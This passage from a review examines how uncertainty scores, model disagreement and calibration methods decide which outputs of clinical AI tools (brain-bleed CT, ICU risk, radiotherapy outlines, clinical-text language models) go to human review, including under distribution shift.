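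Fang and colleagues also monitored an open-source tool that came second in a public competition, and got similar results. The best design for the monitor depended on how common bleeds were. Large networks trained on all the data usually did best, but at 5% prevalence small networks trained on a twentieth of the data did better. They attribute this to the large networks adapting too closely to the training scans, 41% of which showed a bleed.

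Several of the same researchers wrote *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their tools after deployment. The brief overstates the evidence that the monitor reduces radiologists' cognitive burden. It presents the reduction as shown, whereas the preprint estimates the burden from the number of false alarms and describes the reduction as a possible benefit. The brief is more careful about scope, noting that poor image quality or faulty input data can also undermine a tool and that uncertainty is only one part of oversight.

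### Risk prediction in intensive care

Unlike the brain-bleed tool, risk models mostly predict uncommon outcomes, which makes their uncertainty scores harder to test. Lechuga López and colleagues tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their records, chest X-rays or both. They removed the patients whose predictions had the highest entropy and measured how well the model separated the remaining patients with each condition from those without it. They repeated this at many thresholds and averaged the results to get a "selective AUROC".

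If deferral helps, the selective AUROC should be higher than the ordinary AUROC. It was lower for all five standard models. For MedFuse, which combines records and X-rays, it fell from 0.739 to 0.705, and for the model that used records alone, it fell from 0.681 to 0.625. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to class-dependent miscalibration, in which the models are overconfident about patients who have an uncommon condition, so they keep those patients and defer easier ones. Across conditions, a larger calibration error among patients with the condition was associated with a lower selective AUROC.

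Another possible explanation is that selective AUROC can fall even when the probabilities are perfect and the review queue works well. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of some condition and the other 900 have a 1% risk. A model that assigns these risks exactly predicts "no condition" for everyone and is wrong about 39 patients, 30 of them in the high-risk group. Entropy is highest for that group, so reviewing the most uncertain 10% of patients catches 30 of the 39 errors (77%). The remaining patients all have the same 1% risk, so the model can't separate them, and its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.5.

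The fall in AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that deferral made care less safe, though the intensive-care models' uncertainty scores may still have been poor. Counting the errors among deferred and retained patients would be more informative.

Attempts to fix the models also complicate the explanation. Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 0.705. Giving uncommon conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, above the ordinary AUROC of 0.742, but more than doubled overall calibration error. Calibration improved among patients who had the conditions, which fits the researchers' account. They describe the gains in selective prediction as small and rarely significant for individual conditions, so the higher average may depend on a few conditions.

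Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tried to make the uncertainty score itself part of the training. Their models read a hospital note and predict an outcome such as death within seven days of discharge. After training a language model on the notes, they freeze it and train a set of small classifiers on its features, with two extra penalties. The first compares the entropy of each prediction, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the model's error:

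L = −(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u)

Here u is the scaled entropy and a is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. The first penalty is large when the model is certain and wrong. The second penalty pulls each patient's predicted risk toward the event rate among the most similar patients in the training data, and its pull is strongest when those similar patients' outcomes are mixed.

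With CURA, AUROC for seven-day mortality rose from 0.852 to 0.892 and the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015. But only 0.88% of these patients died within seven days, so predicting a 0.88% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.009. All the models did worse than that, probably because their training gave deaths extra weight and inflated the predicted risks. CURA seems to have removed part of this inflation.

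Wang and colleagues also plot the number of missed deaths per 1,000 patients against the share of patients the model handles alone, starting with those it is most certain about. CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods over most of the range. This measure is close to what a hospital needs to know, but the possible gain is limited because 1,000 randomly chosen patients would include only about 9 deaths.

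The paper's other safety measure is the false reassurance rate, the share of patients with the outcome to whom the model gave both low risk and low uncertainty. CURA had the lowest rate on four of five tasks. With the main cut-off of 0.1 for scaled entropy, a patient counts as falsely reassured only if the predicted risk is below about 1.3%, because a higher risk would put the entropy above the cut-off. A useless model that gave every patient a 2% risk would therefore have a perfect false reassurance rate of zero. The rate is informative only alongside the number of patients the model could safely leave unchecked.

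### Checking outlines instead of answers

Some AI tools outline organs or tumours, a task called segmentation. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient shortly before treatment, and software outlines the tumour and nearby organs so that staff can adjust the radiation plan to that day's anatomy. Staff may have to check the outlines while the patient lies on the treatment couch, which leaves them minutes at most.

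An outline can be partly right, so researchers usually measure its overlap with an expert's outline. The Dice score is the most common measure:

Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (sum of the two areas)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. Someone has to choose the score below which an outline counts as wrong, and that choice affects the error rate. A small deviation next to the spinal cord can also matter more than a large one in tissue that receives little radiation, even if it lowers the Dice score less.

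A segmentation model gives a probability for every pixel, so each pixel also has an uncertainty score. These scores are usually highest along borders, where even experts draw slightly different lines. They can show a reviewer where to look within an outline, but ranking outlines for review requires one score per outline. Adding up the pixel scores would favour large organs. For example, a bladder with 2,000 mildly uncertain border pixels would rank above an optic nerve with 60 very uncertain ones.

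Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2019) developed uncertainty scores for each brain structure that *Bayesian QuickNAT* outlines on MRI. They ran the network repeatedly with dropout on and measured how well the outlines of each structure overlapped. This agreement between runs correlated strongly with the Dice score, which measures overlap with a human's outline. However, if every run misses a small tumour, there may be no uncertain border to alert a reviewer, and there are no outlines of the tumour to compare.

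### Which errors stay confident

Confident errors in these studies have several causes, and a different uncertainty score can help with only some of them.

Most of the errors that the brain-bleed monitor failed to flag were missed bleeds, many of them extremely faint. Radiologists labelled the features of 281 scans so that Fang and colleagues could see what influenced agreement between the networks and the tool. Among scans with a bleed, volume had the most influence, with larger bleeds producing more agreement. A very small bleed changes few pixels, so all six systems can classify the scan as normal. Adding a seventh system trained on similar scans might not help much.

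Calcium and some tumours can cause false alarms because they appear bright on CT, as blood does. These look-alikes usually lowered agreement, as they should, but all five networks mistook the closest ones for blood. All five agreed with 21 of the tool's 60 false alarms (35%), so the monitor let these through. It let through a smaller share of the missed bleeds (22%), although there were far more of them.

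A model can be confidently wrong about a patient with a rare condition because the same prediction is right for most other patients. In the intensive-care study, the calibration error that Lechuga López and colleagues report for patients with "other upper respiratory disease" implies that MedFuse gave them, on average, only about an 8% probability of having it, or roughly 92% confidence that they did not. If the record can't distinguish these patients from the many without the condition, no uncertainty score calculated from it will find them, though a better test or more informative data might.

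Some errors get low uncertainty scores because of how the score works. The crop score ranked errors on pneumonia very well, with an AUROC_f of 0.98, but its AUROC_f for lung nodules was 0.37, worse than chance. The average across findings was still 0.83, because the three findings with the worst results made up only 14% of the positive labels. Mahbub and colleagues showed that the network detected nodules about as well as it detected other findings, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with an average of 0.79. Using 16 smaller crops raised the AUROC_f for nodules to 0.59, and using the original five crops with a different network raised it to 0.88. A hospital therefore has to test a score on the particular product and on each finding it cares about.

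### Differences between patient groups

Deferral can widen the gap in accuracy between groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) showed this on five datasets of images and text, including one of chest X-rays. As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy on the rest improved, but it often improved less for groups that had started with lower accuracy, and for some groups it fell.

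This happens when a tool assigns higher confidence to its errors on a group than to its correct answers. In the hypothetical example below, the tool reads 100 scans from each of two groups and defers the uncertain ones to a radiologist.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before deferral | 10 | 40 |
| Scans deferred | 20 | 50 |
| Errors among deferred scans | 8 | 10 |
| Accuracy before deferral | 90% | 60% |
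| Accuracy on the remaining scans | 97.5% | 40% |
| Errors remaining | 2 | 30 |

Accuracy in group B falls from 60% to 40% on the scans the tool keeps. But if the radiologist corrects every error among the deferred scans, patients in group B are still better off, with 30 errors instead of 40. The benefit is unequal, because group B goes from four times as many errors as group A to fifteen times as many, even though the radiologist spends more time on group B's scans.

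Jones and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy in every group when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. The later intensive-care work by Lechuga López and colleagues gives some support for changing the training. With a method designed to make models more reliable across groups, MedFuse's selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.729. That was still below its ordinary AUROC of 0.743, and the groups were patients with and without each condition, not groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity.

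On chest X-rays, Mahbub and colleagues found that the crop score had an AUROC_f of 0.784 for both women and men. By age, it was 0.820 for patients under 40 and 0.751 for those aged 60 to 80, but with another network it was slightly higher in the older group. Even if AUROC_f is equal across groups, a shared threshold will send fewer of a group's errors to review if that group's scores are lower overall, because AUROC_f only measures how well the score ranks cases within each group.

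### The results on one scale

Only two of the studies in this section give enough detail to compare the share of outputs reviewed with the share of errors caught. Of the others, Bernhardt and colleagues report ranking measures, Lechuga López and colleagues report performance on the patients who remain, and Wang and colleagues plot missed events as a curve. Random review would, on average, catch a share of errors equal to the share of outputs reviewed. The last column of the table gives the most that any ranking could catch with the same number of reviews.

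The two studies define errors differently, so the table can't show which score is better. In both, reviewing a small share of outputs, chosen by score, found errors at more than twice the rate of random checking. It caught a little over half of the errors that a perfect ranking would have caught, but left most errors unreviewed. The figures for the narrow rule are approximate because they were converted from percentages that Fang and colleagues reported.

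| Study and review rule | Error rate | Outputs reviewed | Errors caught | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, any disagreement, test set | 20% | 45% | 77% | 100% |
| Fang and colleagues, narrow rule, emergency setting | 15% | 5% | 21% | 35% |
| Mahbub and colleagues, top 1,091 X-rays | 25% (by definition) | 4.3% | 10% | 17% |
| Mahbub and colleagues, top 2,349 X-rays | 25% (by definition) | 9.2% | 20% | 37% |
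| Mahbub and colleagues, top 3,732 X-rays | 25% (by definition) | 14.6% | 30% | 58% |

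## Evidence from language models that handle clinical text

A brain-bleed tool gives one of two answers, so researchers can easily count its wrong outputs. A language model may also give a single label, such as how urgently a patient needs care, or it may write a diagnosis with reasons or a two-page summary of a hospital stay. A summary can contain 19 correct statements and one wrong dose, or leave out an allergy without stating anything false. Researchers have to decide what counts as one output before they can test whether uncertainty scores flag the errors in such text.

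### Claims, sentences and whole notes

The unit of review is the piece of text that a reviewer judges right or wrong. A single claim is the easiest to judge, but someone has to split the text into claims first. Sentences are easy to separate, but one such as "takes warfarin 5 mg for atrial fibrillation" contains a drug, a dose and a reason, any of which could be wrong. Doctors usually sign whole notes, so a hospital may care most about whether a note contains any error.

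If every claim in a note has an error probability, the hospital can combine the probabilities into one score for the note in several ways. Suppose note A has 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and note B has four claims, one with a 30% chance and three with a 1% chance.

| Score for the note | Note A | Note B | Reviewed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one error | 0.33 | 0.32 | A |
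| Expected number of errors | 0.40 | 0.33 | A |
| Average error probability per claim | 0.02 | 0.08 | B |
| Highest error probability of any claim | 0.02 | 0.30 | B |

The first two scores put long notes near the top even when each claim in them is unlikely to be wrong. On average, a reviewer would find 0.40 errors by checking all 20 claims in note A, 0.33 by checking all four in note B, and 0.30 by checking only the doubtful claim in note B. If each claim takes the same time to check, ranking claims therefore makes better use of limited review time, although it leaves most notes only partly checked.

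Multiplying the claims' chances of being right gives the chance that a note has no errors only if errors are independent, but errors often share a cause. If a model summarises the wrong scan, every claim it takes from that scan may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, more notes are error-free than the multiplication implies.

None of these scores can flag a missing statement, because there is no claim to score. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions separately. It gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record and wrote a report with a verdict. Depending on the system, the cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of the claims in the reports, but the reports covered only 60% to 84% of the findings the question required. A reviewer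 who checked every claim would not have noticed the missing findings without a list of the required ones.

A label and a written answer from the same model can also differ. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on how urgently people with various symptoms needed care. Each model chose one of four urgency labels and separately replied in prose, which another model rated for urgency. When the two differed, the prose conveyed the lower urgency 91% of the time on average. In clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7's label was not urgent enough 7% of the time, and its prose 26% of the time. A common failure was to recommend calling a doctor first and mention the emergency department only later. A label could therefore be correct and have a low uncertainty score while the patient reads advice that is not urgent enough.

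### Ranking patients by past corrections

The most detailed test of a review queue for clinical text concerns lines of therapy, the successive stages of a cancer patient's treatment. Researchers comparing patients on their third line, for example, need to know when each line began. Records rarely include this, so someone has to decide at each change of drugs whether a new line started or the old one continued.

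Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini make these decisions for 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already classified the same treatment histories for an earlier study, so the researchers could simulate a review by revealing the clinicians' answers a few patients at a time.

The model got 56 of 780 decisions wrong, or 7%. Oni and colleagues counted a patient as correct only if every decision was right, and by that standard about 30% of patients had at least one error. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of decisions but only 5% of errors. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of decisions and 34% of errors, because the right answer depends on whether doctors planned the transplant from the start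 or turned to it after a relapse. Regimens that stopped and later resumed made up another 6% of decisions and 23% of errors. Checking only the transplant changes and resumed regimens would have found 57% of the errors by reviewing 15% of decisions, though nobody could have chosen that rule with confidence before seeing the results.

Their ranking method learns such patterns during the review. It sorts drug changes into groups (switched, added, removed or repeated, with finer divisions where the data support them) and estimates how often clinicians overturn the model's decisions in each group. The first step is to estimate how often clinicians start a new line for changes in group g:

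r = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of changes in the group that clinicians have reviewed, and a is the number they counted as new lines. If the model decides "same line", the starting estimate π of its error probability is r. If it decides "new line", π is 1 − r. The second step updates π with the clinicians' verdicts on the same kind of decision in the same group:

p̂ = (e + 4π) / (m + 4)

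Clinicians have reviewed m such decisions and overturned e of them. The formula is the average of a Beta-binomial model, a standard way to estimate a rate from few observations. It gives the starting estimate, π, the weight of four reviewed decisions, so the result depends mostly on π at first and increasingly on the observed error rate as reviews accumulate.

Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten resumed regimens and counted three as new lines, so r is 0.33. The model classified six of the ten as "same line", and clinicians overturned one of those classifications. The estimated error probability for the next "same line" classification is (1 + 4 × 0.33) / (6 + 4), or about 0.23. If clinicians had reviewed 60 such classifications and overturned 10, the estimate would be about 0.18, close to the observed rate of 0.17.

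A patient's score is the product of the confidence values, 1 − p̂, for all decisions about that patient. In each round, clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, and the method then recalculates every score. The researchers also added the clinicians' decisions to the model's prompt as precedents. They did this for every ranking they compared, so differences in the rankings' results come from the choice of patients.

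The simulation used 100 random subsets of 100 patients, with seven patients reviewed in each round. The table shows how many patients clinicians had to review before no more than 5% of the subset had an undetected error.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed to reach 5% | Unreviewed patients fully correct after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
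| Past clinician corrections | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

Ranking by the model's stated confidence did better than random order, but this may reflect the length of patients' treatment histories rather than which decisions were doubtful. The model rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. Multiplying such similar ratings gives a score that depends mostly on how many decisions a patient has, so the ranking put patients with long histories first, and longer histories have more chances to contain an error. The researchers did not test a ranking by length alone, which would have shown how much the other two rankings added.

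Reviewers in a real project would also have to check more than 44.6% of patients, because they would not know when the error had fallen to 5%. They could add up the estimated error probabilities of the unreviewed patients and stop when the total implied an error of 5%. With the scores from past corrections, they would typically stop after reviewing 56% of patients, when the true error was 2.1%. With the model's stated confidence, they would continue until they had reviewed 84%.

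The method works only if the reviewer's verdict can serve as the reference label. That is reasonable when a clinician reads a treatment history, but the method would not help with a tool whose errors become apparent only when a cancer appears. The method also gives the same score to every decision of the same kind in the same group. The model made three errors among the 488 switches to a different drug class, and each would look about as safe as the 485 correct decisions.

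The evidence comes from one disease and one small, inexpensive model, and all four researchers work at Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company that uses such classifications in its own studies. The narrow confidence interval around 44.6% (43.5% to 45.7%) shows how much the result varies between overlapping samples, not how much it would vary with new patients, because any two subsets of 100 drawn from the same 136 patients share about 74 patients on average.

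### Confidence that the model states

In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used a model's stated confidence to check the reference labels for a system that extracts details such as dosing and visit schedules from clinical-trial protocols. GPT-5 compared three candidate answers for each detail, one from a person and two from other models, then gave a final answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Two experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and upheld 35. They also upheld all 24 answers randomly chosen from the rest.

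A useful score should produce that pattern, but the sample is too small to show that this score is useful. If both groups had the same error rate, all five errors would still fall among the 40 low-confidence answers about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in the other 24 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 12%, about the same as the rate in the low-confidence group. Babaeipour and colleagues, who work at the company that developed the system, estimate that their labels are about as accurate as those from two people working independently, but the check can't establish that.

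In the hospital-record test by Chatrath and colleagues, the expected calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.05 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.26 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. The Gemini systems used only a few distinct confidence values, so many cases would be tied in a review queue. Chatrath and colleagues report calibration but not ranking quality, so the results don't show how many errors reviewers would find near the top of the queue.

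### Letting the model decline a case

When a model can answer "I don't know," its answers determine which cases go to a person. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, measures how well models select these cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earned full points if correct and lost the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

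Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses, with accuracy close to the radiologists', but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases.

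Models' accuracy on the test has improved quickly. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) described the first version, on which the best model diagnosed about 30% of cases correctly, compared with 83% for radiologists. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%, ahead of the 45% scored by radiology trainees (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). The lab plans to keep adding new models to version 2.0, so its rankings may soon change.

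The scoring rule is lenient for a medical test. A confident answer gains as many points when right as it loses when wrong, so it raises the score on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Under Chow's rule, this corresponds to a referral threshold of a 50% chance of error, but most hospitals would want a radiologist to see a case at a much lower risk. The total score also combines accuracy with confidence, so it can't show how many of a model's errors a hospital would catch by reviewing the model's low-confidence answers.

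CliniCARE-Bench tested 16 systems that could answer "yes" or "no", or say that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. When one of the last two verdicts was right, the systems still answered "yes" or "no" 21% to 55% of the time, depending on the system. When the record did settle the question, they declined to decide 7% to 17% of the time. Only 46% to 67% of their "lack of data" verdicts were right.

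### Agreement between answers

A hospital can get several answers to the same question and review the cases where they differ, instead of relying on one answer's stated confidence. The answers may come from different prompts, different models or repeated runs of the same model.

*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from different prompts. The model reads notes from children's epilepsy clinics in Uganda and proposes three drug regimens in order of preference. It started with no local guidance and often followed Western prescribing habits. Over 15 rounds, the system compared its proposals for 50 patients with the local doctors' prescriptions and revised its written instructions. The researchers kept the five versions that did best on another 20 patients.

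For a new patient, each version gives 85% of its vote to the regimen it ranks first, 11% to the second and 4% to the third. If the five versions have equal weight, a regimen that all of them rank first scores 0.85. If one version ranks it second instead, the score falls to 0.70.

The top regimen matched the doctor's prescription 70% of the time in one group of patients and 75% in another. Rajesh and colleagues report 95% precision among the most confident half of cases and 99% among the most confident quarter. If those figures also refer to the top regimen, doctors who reviewed the less confident half would see about nine in ten of the mismatches, which would be one of the strongest results for any uncertainty score. It would also be another example of a score that ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated, since it can't exceed 0.85 even where precision is 99%. However, the reference label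 is what the local doctor prescribed, so a "correct" output isn't necessarily the best treatment.

Chatrath and colleagues used agreement between different models to create their reference labels. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all 750 cases using detailed criteria that clinicians had approved. The models were unanimous on 556 cases, split two to one on 183 and gave three different verdicts on 11. In a sample of 75 cases, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of the 24 majority verdicts. They sided with the outvoted model in the other six, so a reviewer of a split case should probably see that model's reasons too.

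This is encouraging, but the clinicians worked from the three models' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they would probably have missed any laboratory result that all three models missed. Even if the reviewers had been fully independent, 46 agreements out of 46 would be compatible with an error rate of about 6%, or about 35 wrong labels among the 556 unanimous cases. The split cases were also harder for people. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them, and agreed less often where the models had split.

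Repeated runs of one model gave much weaker assurance. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 cases. The systems chose from four fixed verdicts, so answers didn't need to be grouped by meaning, and discrete semantic entropy is the entropy of the verdicts. It is zero if all three runs agree, 0.92 bits if two agree and 1.58 bits if none do. The table shows their results under a rule that clinicians check every case where any of a system's three runs disagree.

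| System | Error rate of one run | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Unanimous verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27% | 20% | 43% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 23% | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 22% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 31% | 47% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 24% | 44% | 20% |

The rule finds errors at about 1.5 to 2.3 times the rate of random checking. However, it misses around half of the errors or more for four of the five models, including nearly two-thirds for GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rates aren't typical of clinical work, because the researchers included extra cases that the record could not settle. Three of the five models had voted on the reference labels, which may have made their results look better.

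Repeated sampling misses these errors because it changes only the random choices a model makes while generating text. The training data, the instructions and the patient's record stay the same. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q on each run, K independent runs all give that answer with probability q^K. For ten runs, this is about 0.001 when q is 0.5, 0.60 when q is 0.95 and 0.90 when q is 0.99. More runs give a more precise estimate of q but don't show whether the answer is right.

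Different models can make the same error too. One CliniCARE-Bench case concerned a patient with liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had tested the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there, and the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, and 12 of those answered "yes". Seven of the 13 ruled out an infection without a test result to support this. Confidence ranged from 78% to 100% for the 13 systems, and was 0%, 50% and 95% for the three that gave the right verdict. If a hospital had picked three of the 16 systems at random, there would have been a 39% chance that all three answered "yes", in which case an agreement score would have marked the case as safe.

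A model's repeated answers can also agree when a case has no single right answer. AcuityBench includes 217 descriptions of symptoms on which emergency physicians disagreed about how urgently the person needed care. Linzmayer and colleagues sampled each model five times per case and found that the models' answers generally varied less than the physicians' judgments. Five samples only roughly show how much a model's answers vary, but a hospital that ranked these cases by sampling agreement would probably put many of them too low in the queue for human review.

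## Calibration when patients, equipment or practice change

Ranking by uncertainty helps only if the score still works after a hospital changes its scanner, its referral policy or its definition of a disease. Such a change can make the stated probabilities inaccurate, put the review queue in the wrong order, or both.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers describe a distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same. Here, x is the input, such as a head scan, and y is the true answer.

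In an input shift (or covariate shift), the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but the chance P(y|x) that a given input has a given answer does not. Suppose a hospital replaces its CT scanner and the new images are grainier. The tool now receives many images of a kind that was rare in its training data, although a radiologist would interpret each one as before. In practice, a new scanner often changes P(y|x) too. If it blurs fine detail, for example, a patient whose image looks clean is more likely than before to have a small bleed.

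In a prevalence shift (or label shift), the share of patients with the disease, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs among diseased patients and among healthy patients, P(x|y), does not. This happens when a hospital moves a tool from emergency patients to screening, where most people are healthy.

In a shift of meaning (or concept shift), P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different answer. For example, a tool that predicts from a chest X-ray who will need intensive care may have been trained on patients with influenza and bacterial pneumonia. If a new virus produces similar X-rays but makes patients sicker, the tool will underestimate their risk. A new diagnostic standard also changes P(y|x). If a department lowers the size at which it follows up a lung nodule from 8 mm to 6 mm, "no follow-up" immediately becomes the wrong answer for a 7 mm nodule, although the patient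 and image have not changed.

### When the disease becomes rarer

A prevalence shift is the easiest change to work through because Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities exactly. For example, a hospital might take a tool whose probabilities are calibrated in an emergency department where 20% of scans show a bleed, and start using it where only 5% do.

Of 40 emergency scans with a stated bleed probability of 0.80, 32 show a bleed and 8 do not. In the new setting, bleeds are a quarter as common, so the same number of patients would produce 8 scans with a bleed at this stated probability. Scans without a bleed are slightly more common (95% of all scans instead of 80%), so the 8 without a bleed would become 9.5. The true probability of a bleed is therefore 8/17.5, or about 0.46.

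The general rule multiplies the odds of a bleed by the change in the prevalence odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Here p is the stated probability, p′ is the corrected probability, and π and π′ are the old and new prevalences. In this example, the odds fall to about 21% of their previous value.

| Stated probability of a bleed | True probability at 5% prevalence | Error probability before | Error probability after |
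|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last two columns assume that the tool always gives the more probable answer. A queue based on the old probabilities starts with the scan at 0.50. After the correction, that scan falls to third place, and the scan at 0.80, which had looked fairly safe, moves to the top.

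Most products would not update their answers. For a scan scored at 0.55, where the true probability is now about 0.20, the tool would still display "bleed" and be wrong about 80% of the time. The "no bleed" answers have become safer, so a hospital that doesn't correct for prevalence will use part of its review budget on answers that need less checking than before.

The correction also assumes that bleeds look the same in both places. Screening tends to find disease earlier, when it is smaller and fainter, so P(x|y) often changes along with the prevalence.

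### Why no method can guarantee calibration without labels

A method that calibrates probabilities using only a new hospital's unlabelled scans may work well in many hospitals, but it cannot guarantee calibration in all of them.

1. A method without labels from the new hospital can use only that hospital's inputs, the tool's outputs for them, and whatever the developers knew beforehand.

2. Two hospitals can have identical inputs and different true answers. Suppose both see the same mix of chest X-rays, including the same share with a certain hazy pattern. At North hospital, 90% of patients with the pattern have the disease. At South hospital, where another illness produces the same pattern, only 50% do.

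3. The method receives the same information from both hospitals, so it gives the hazy X-rays the same probability in both.

4. Calibration requires 0.90 at North and 0.50 at South. No single number is both, and whatever the method returns will be at least 20 percentage points off in one of the hospitals.

The same reasoning applies to the review queue. Suppose the tool is wrong on 30% of hazy X-rays and 10% of clear ones at North, and the reverse is true at South. A method that uses only the X-rays will rank hazy and clear images in the same order at both hospitals, which will be backwards at one of them.

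The argument still holds if the method also reads the referral letter or the patient's travel history. Those inputs would distinguish the two hospitals, but the argument then applies to any two hospitals that match on them as well, or to one hospital before and after a new disease arrives.

A better objection is that step 2 exaggerates how much the answers can vary. A large, dense clot on a head CT is blood in every hospital. When the input nearly settles the answer, P(y|x) can differ little between hospitals. The argument therefore has less practical force for clear-cut findings, but the objection doesn't weaken it for ambiguous scans or predictions about the future.

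### What assumptions can restore

Someone who is willing to assume which kind of shift has occurred can recover some of what the argument rules out.

If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can correct every probability with the odds formula, and it may not even need labels to find the new prevalence. The share of scans the tool flags, r, depends on the prevalence, the tool's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, so:

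new prevalence = (r − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

At the accuracy Fang and colleagues measured for the brain-bleed tool (59.5% sensitivity and a 3.7% false-alarm rate), 1,000 outpatient scans would produce 66 flags. From these figures, the formula correctly estimates a prevalence of about 5%. If a software update had raised the false-alarm rate to 5%, the same 66 flags would imply a prevalence of about 3%. The flag count alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

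If only the mix of inputs has changed, the true probability of the outcome for each kind of input is the same as before. The hospital can then estimate how well the tool is calibrated on today's mix by reusing its old labelled cases and giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. This requires some old cases of every kind in today's mix. For example, reweighting scans from the old machine can't show how the tool handles an artefact that only the new machine produces.

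If the meaning has changed, the old labels are wrong for the new situation, and the hospital needs new ones.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption about what has changed. For example, if new scans look like neither the old scans with bleeds nor those without, more than the prevalence of bleeds has changed. But unlabelled data can't confirm an assumption, because the relationship between inputs and labels can change without any change in the inputs.

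### A thyroid tool on a second set of images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) is the standard reference on calibration under shift. It found that temperature scaling, which works well on data like those used to fit it, often fails after even a moderate shift. Ensembles usually gave better-calibrated probabilities than single models. Later medical studies have tested whether ensembles are good enough to decide which cases need review.

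Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five networks to judge whether a thyroid lump is cancerous. Their system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if their average probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise, it recommends a needle biopsy when that probability is high and suggests no biopsy when it is low. They tested the system on held-out images from the collection used to develop it, then applied a frozen version to 614 images from a second public collection.

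The table compares the two collections. The last three rows come from the counts that Sadib and colleagues report, with a biopsy recommendation counted as the answer "cancer".

| | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 | 614 |
| Share with cancer | 71% | 38% |
| AUROC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Error rate if no image goes to review | 11% | 33% |
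| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Share of errors among those images | 71% | 59% |
| Error rate on the remaining images | 5% | 37% |

The system sent 31% of the original images to a radiologist, and these included 71% of its errors. It sent about twice that share of the unfamiliar images, 63%, but these included only 59% of its errors, about as many as choosing images at random would have found. Its answers were wrong on more than a third of the unfamiliar images it did not send.

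A stricter version did better, but it sent 84% of the second collection to a radiologist, and 22 of the remaining 100 answers were still wrong. Sadib and colleagues had chosen this version in advance for the external test, so the table's 63% is a later comparison that matches the setting used on the original images.

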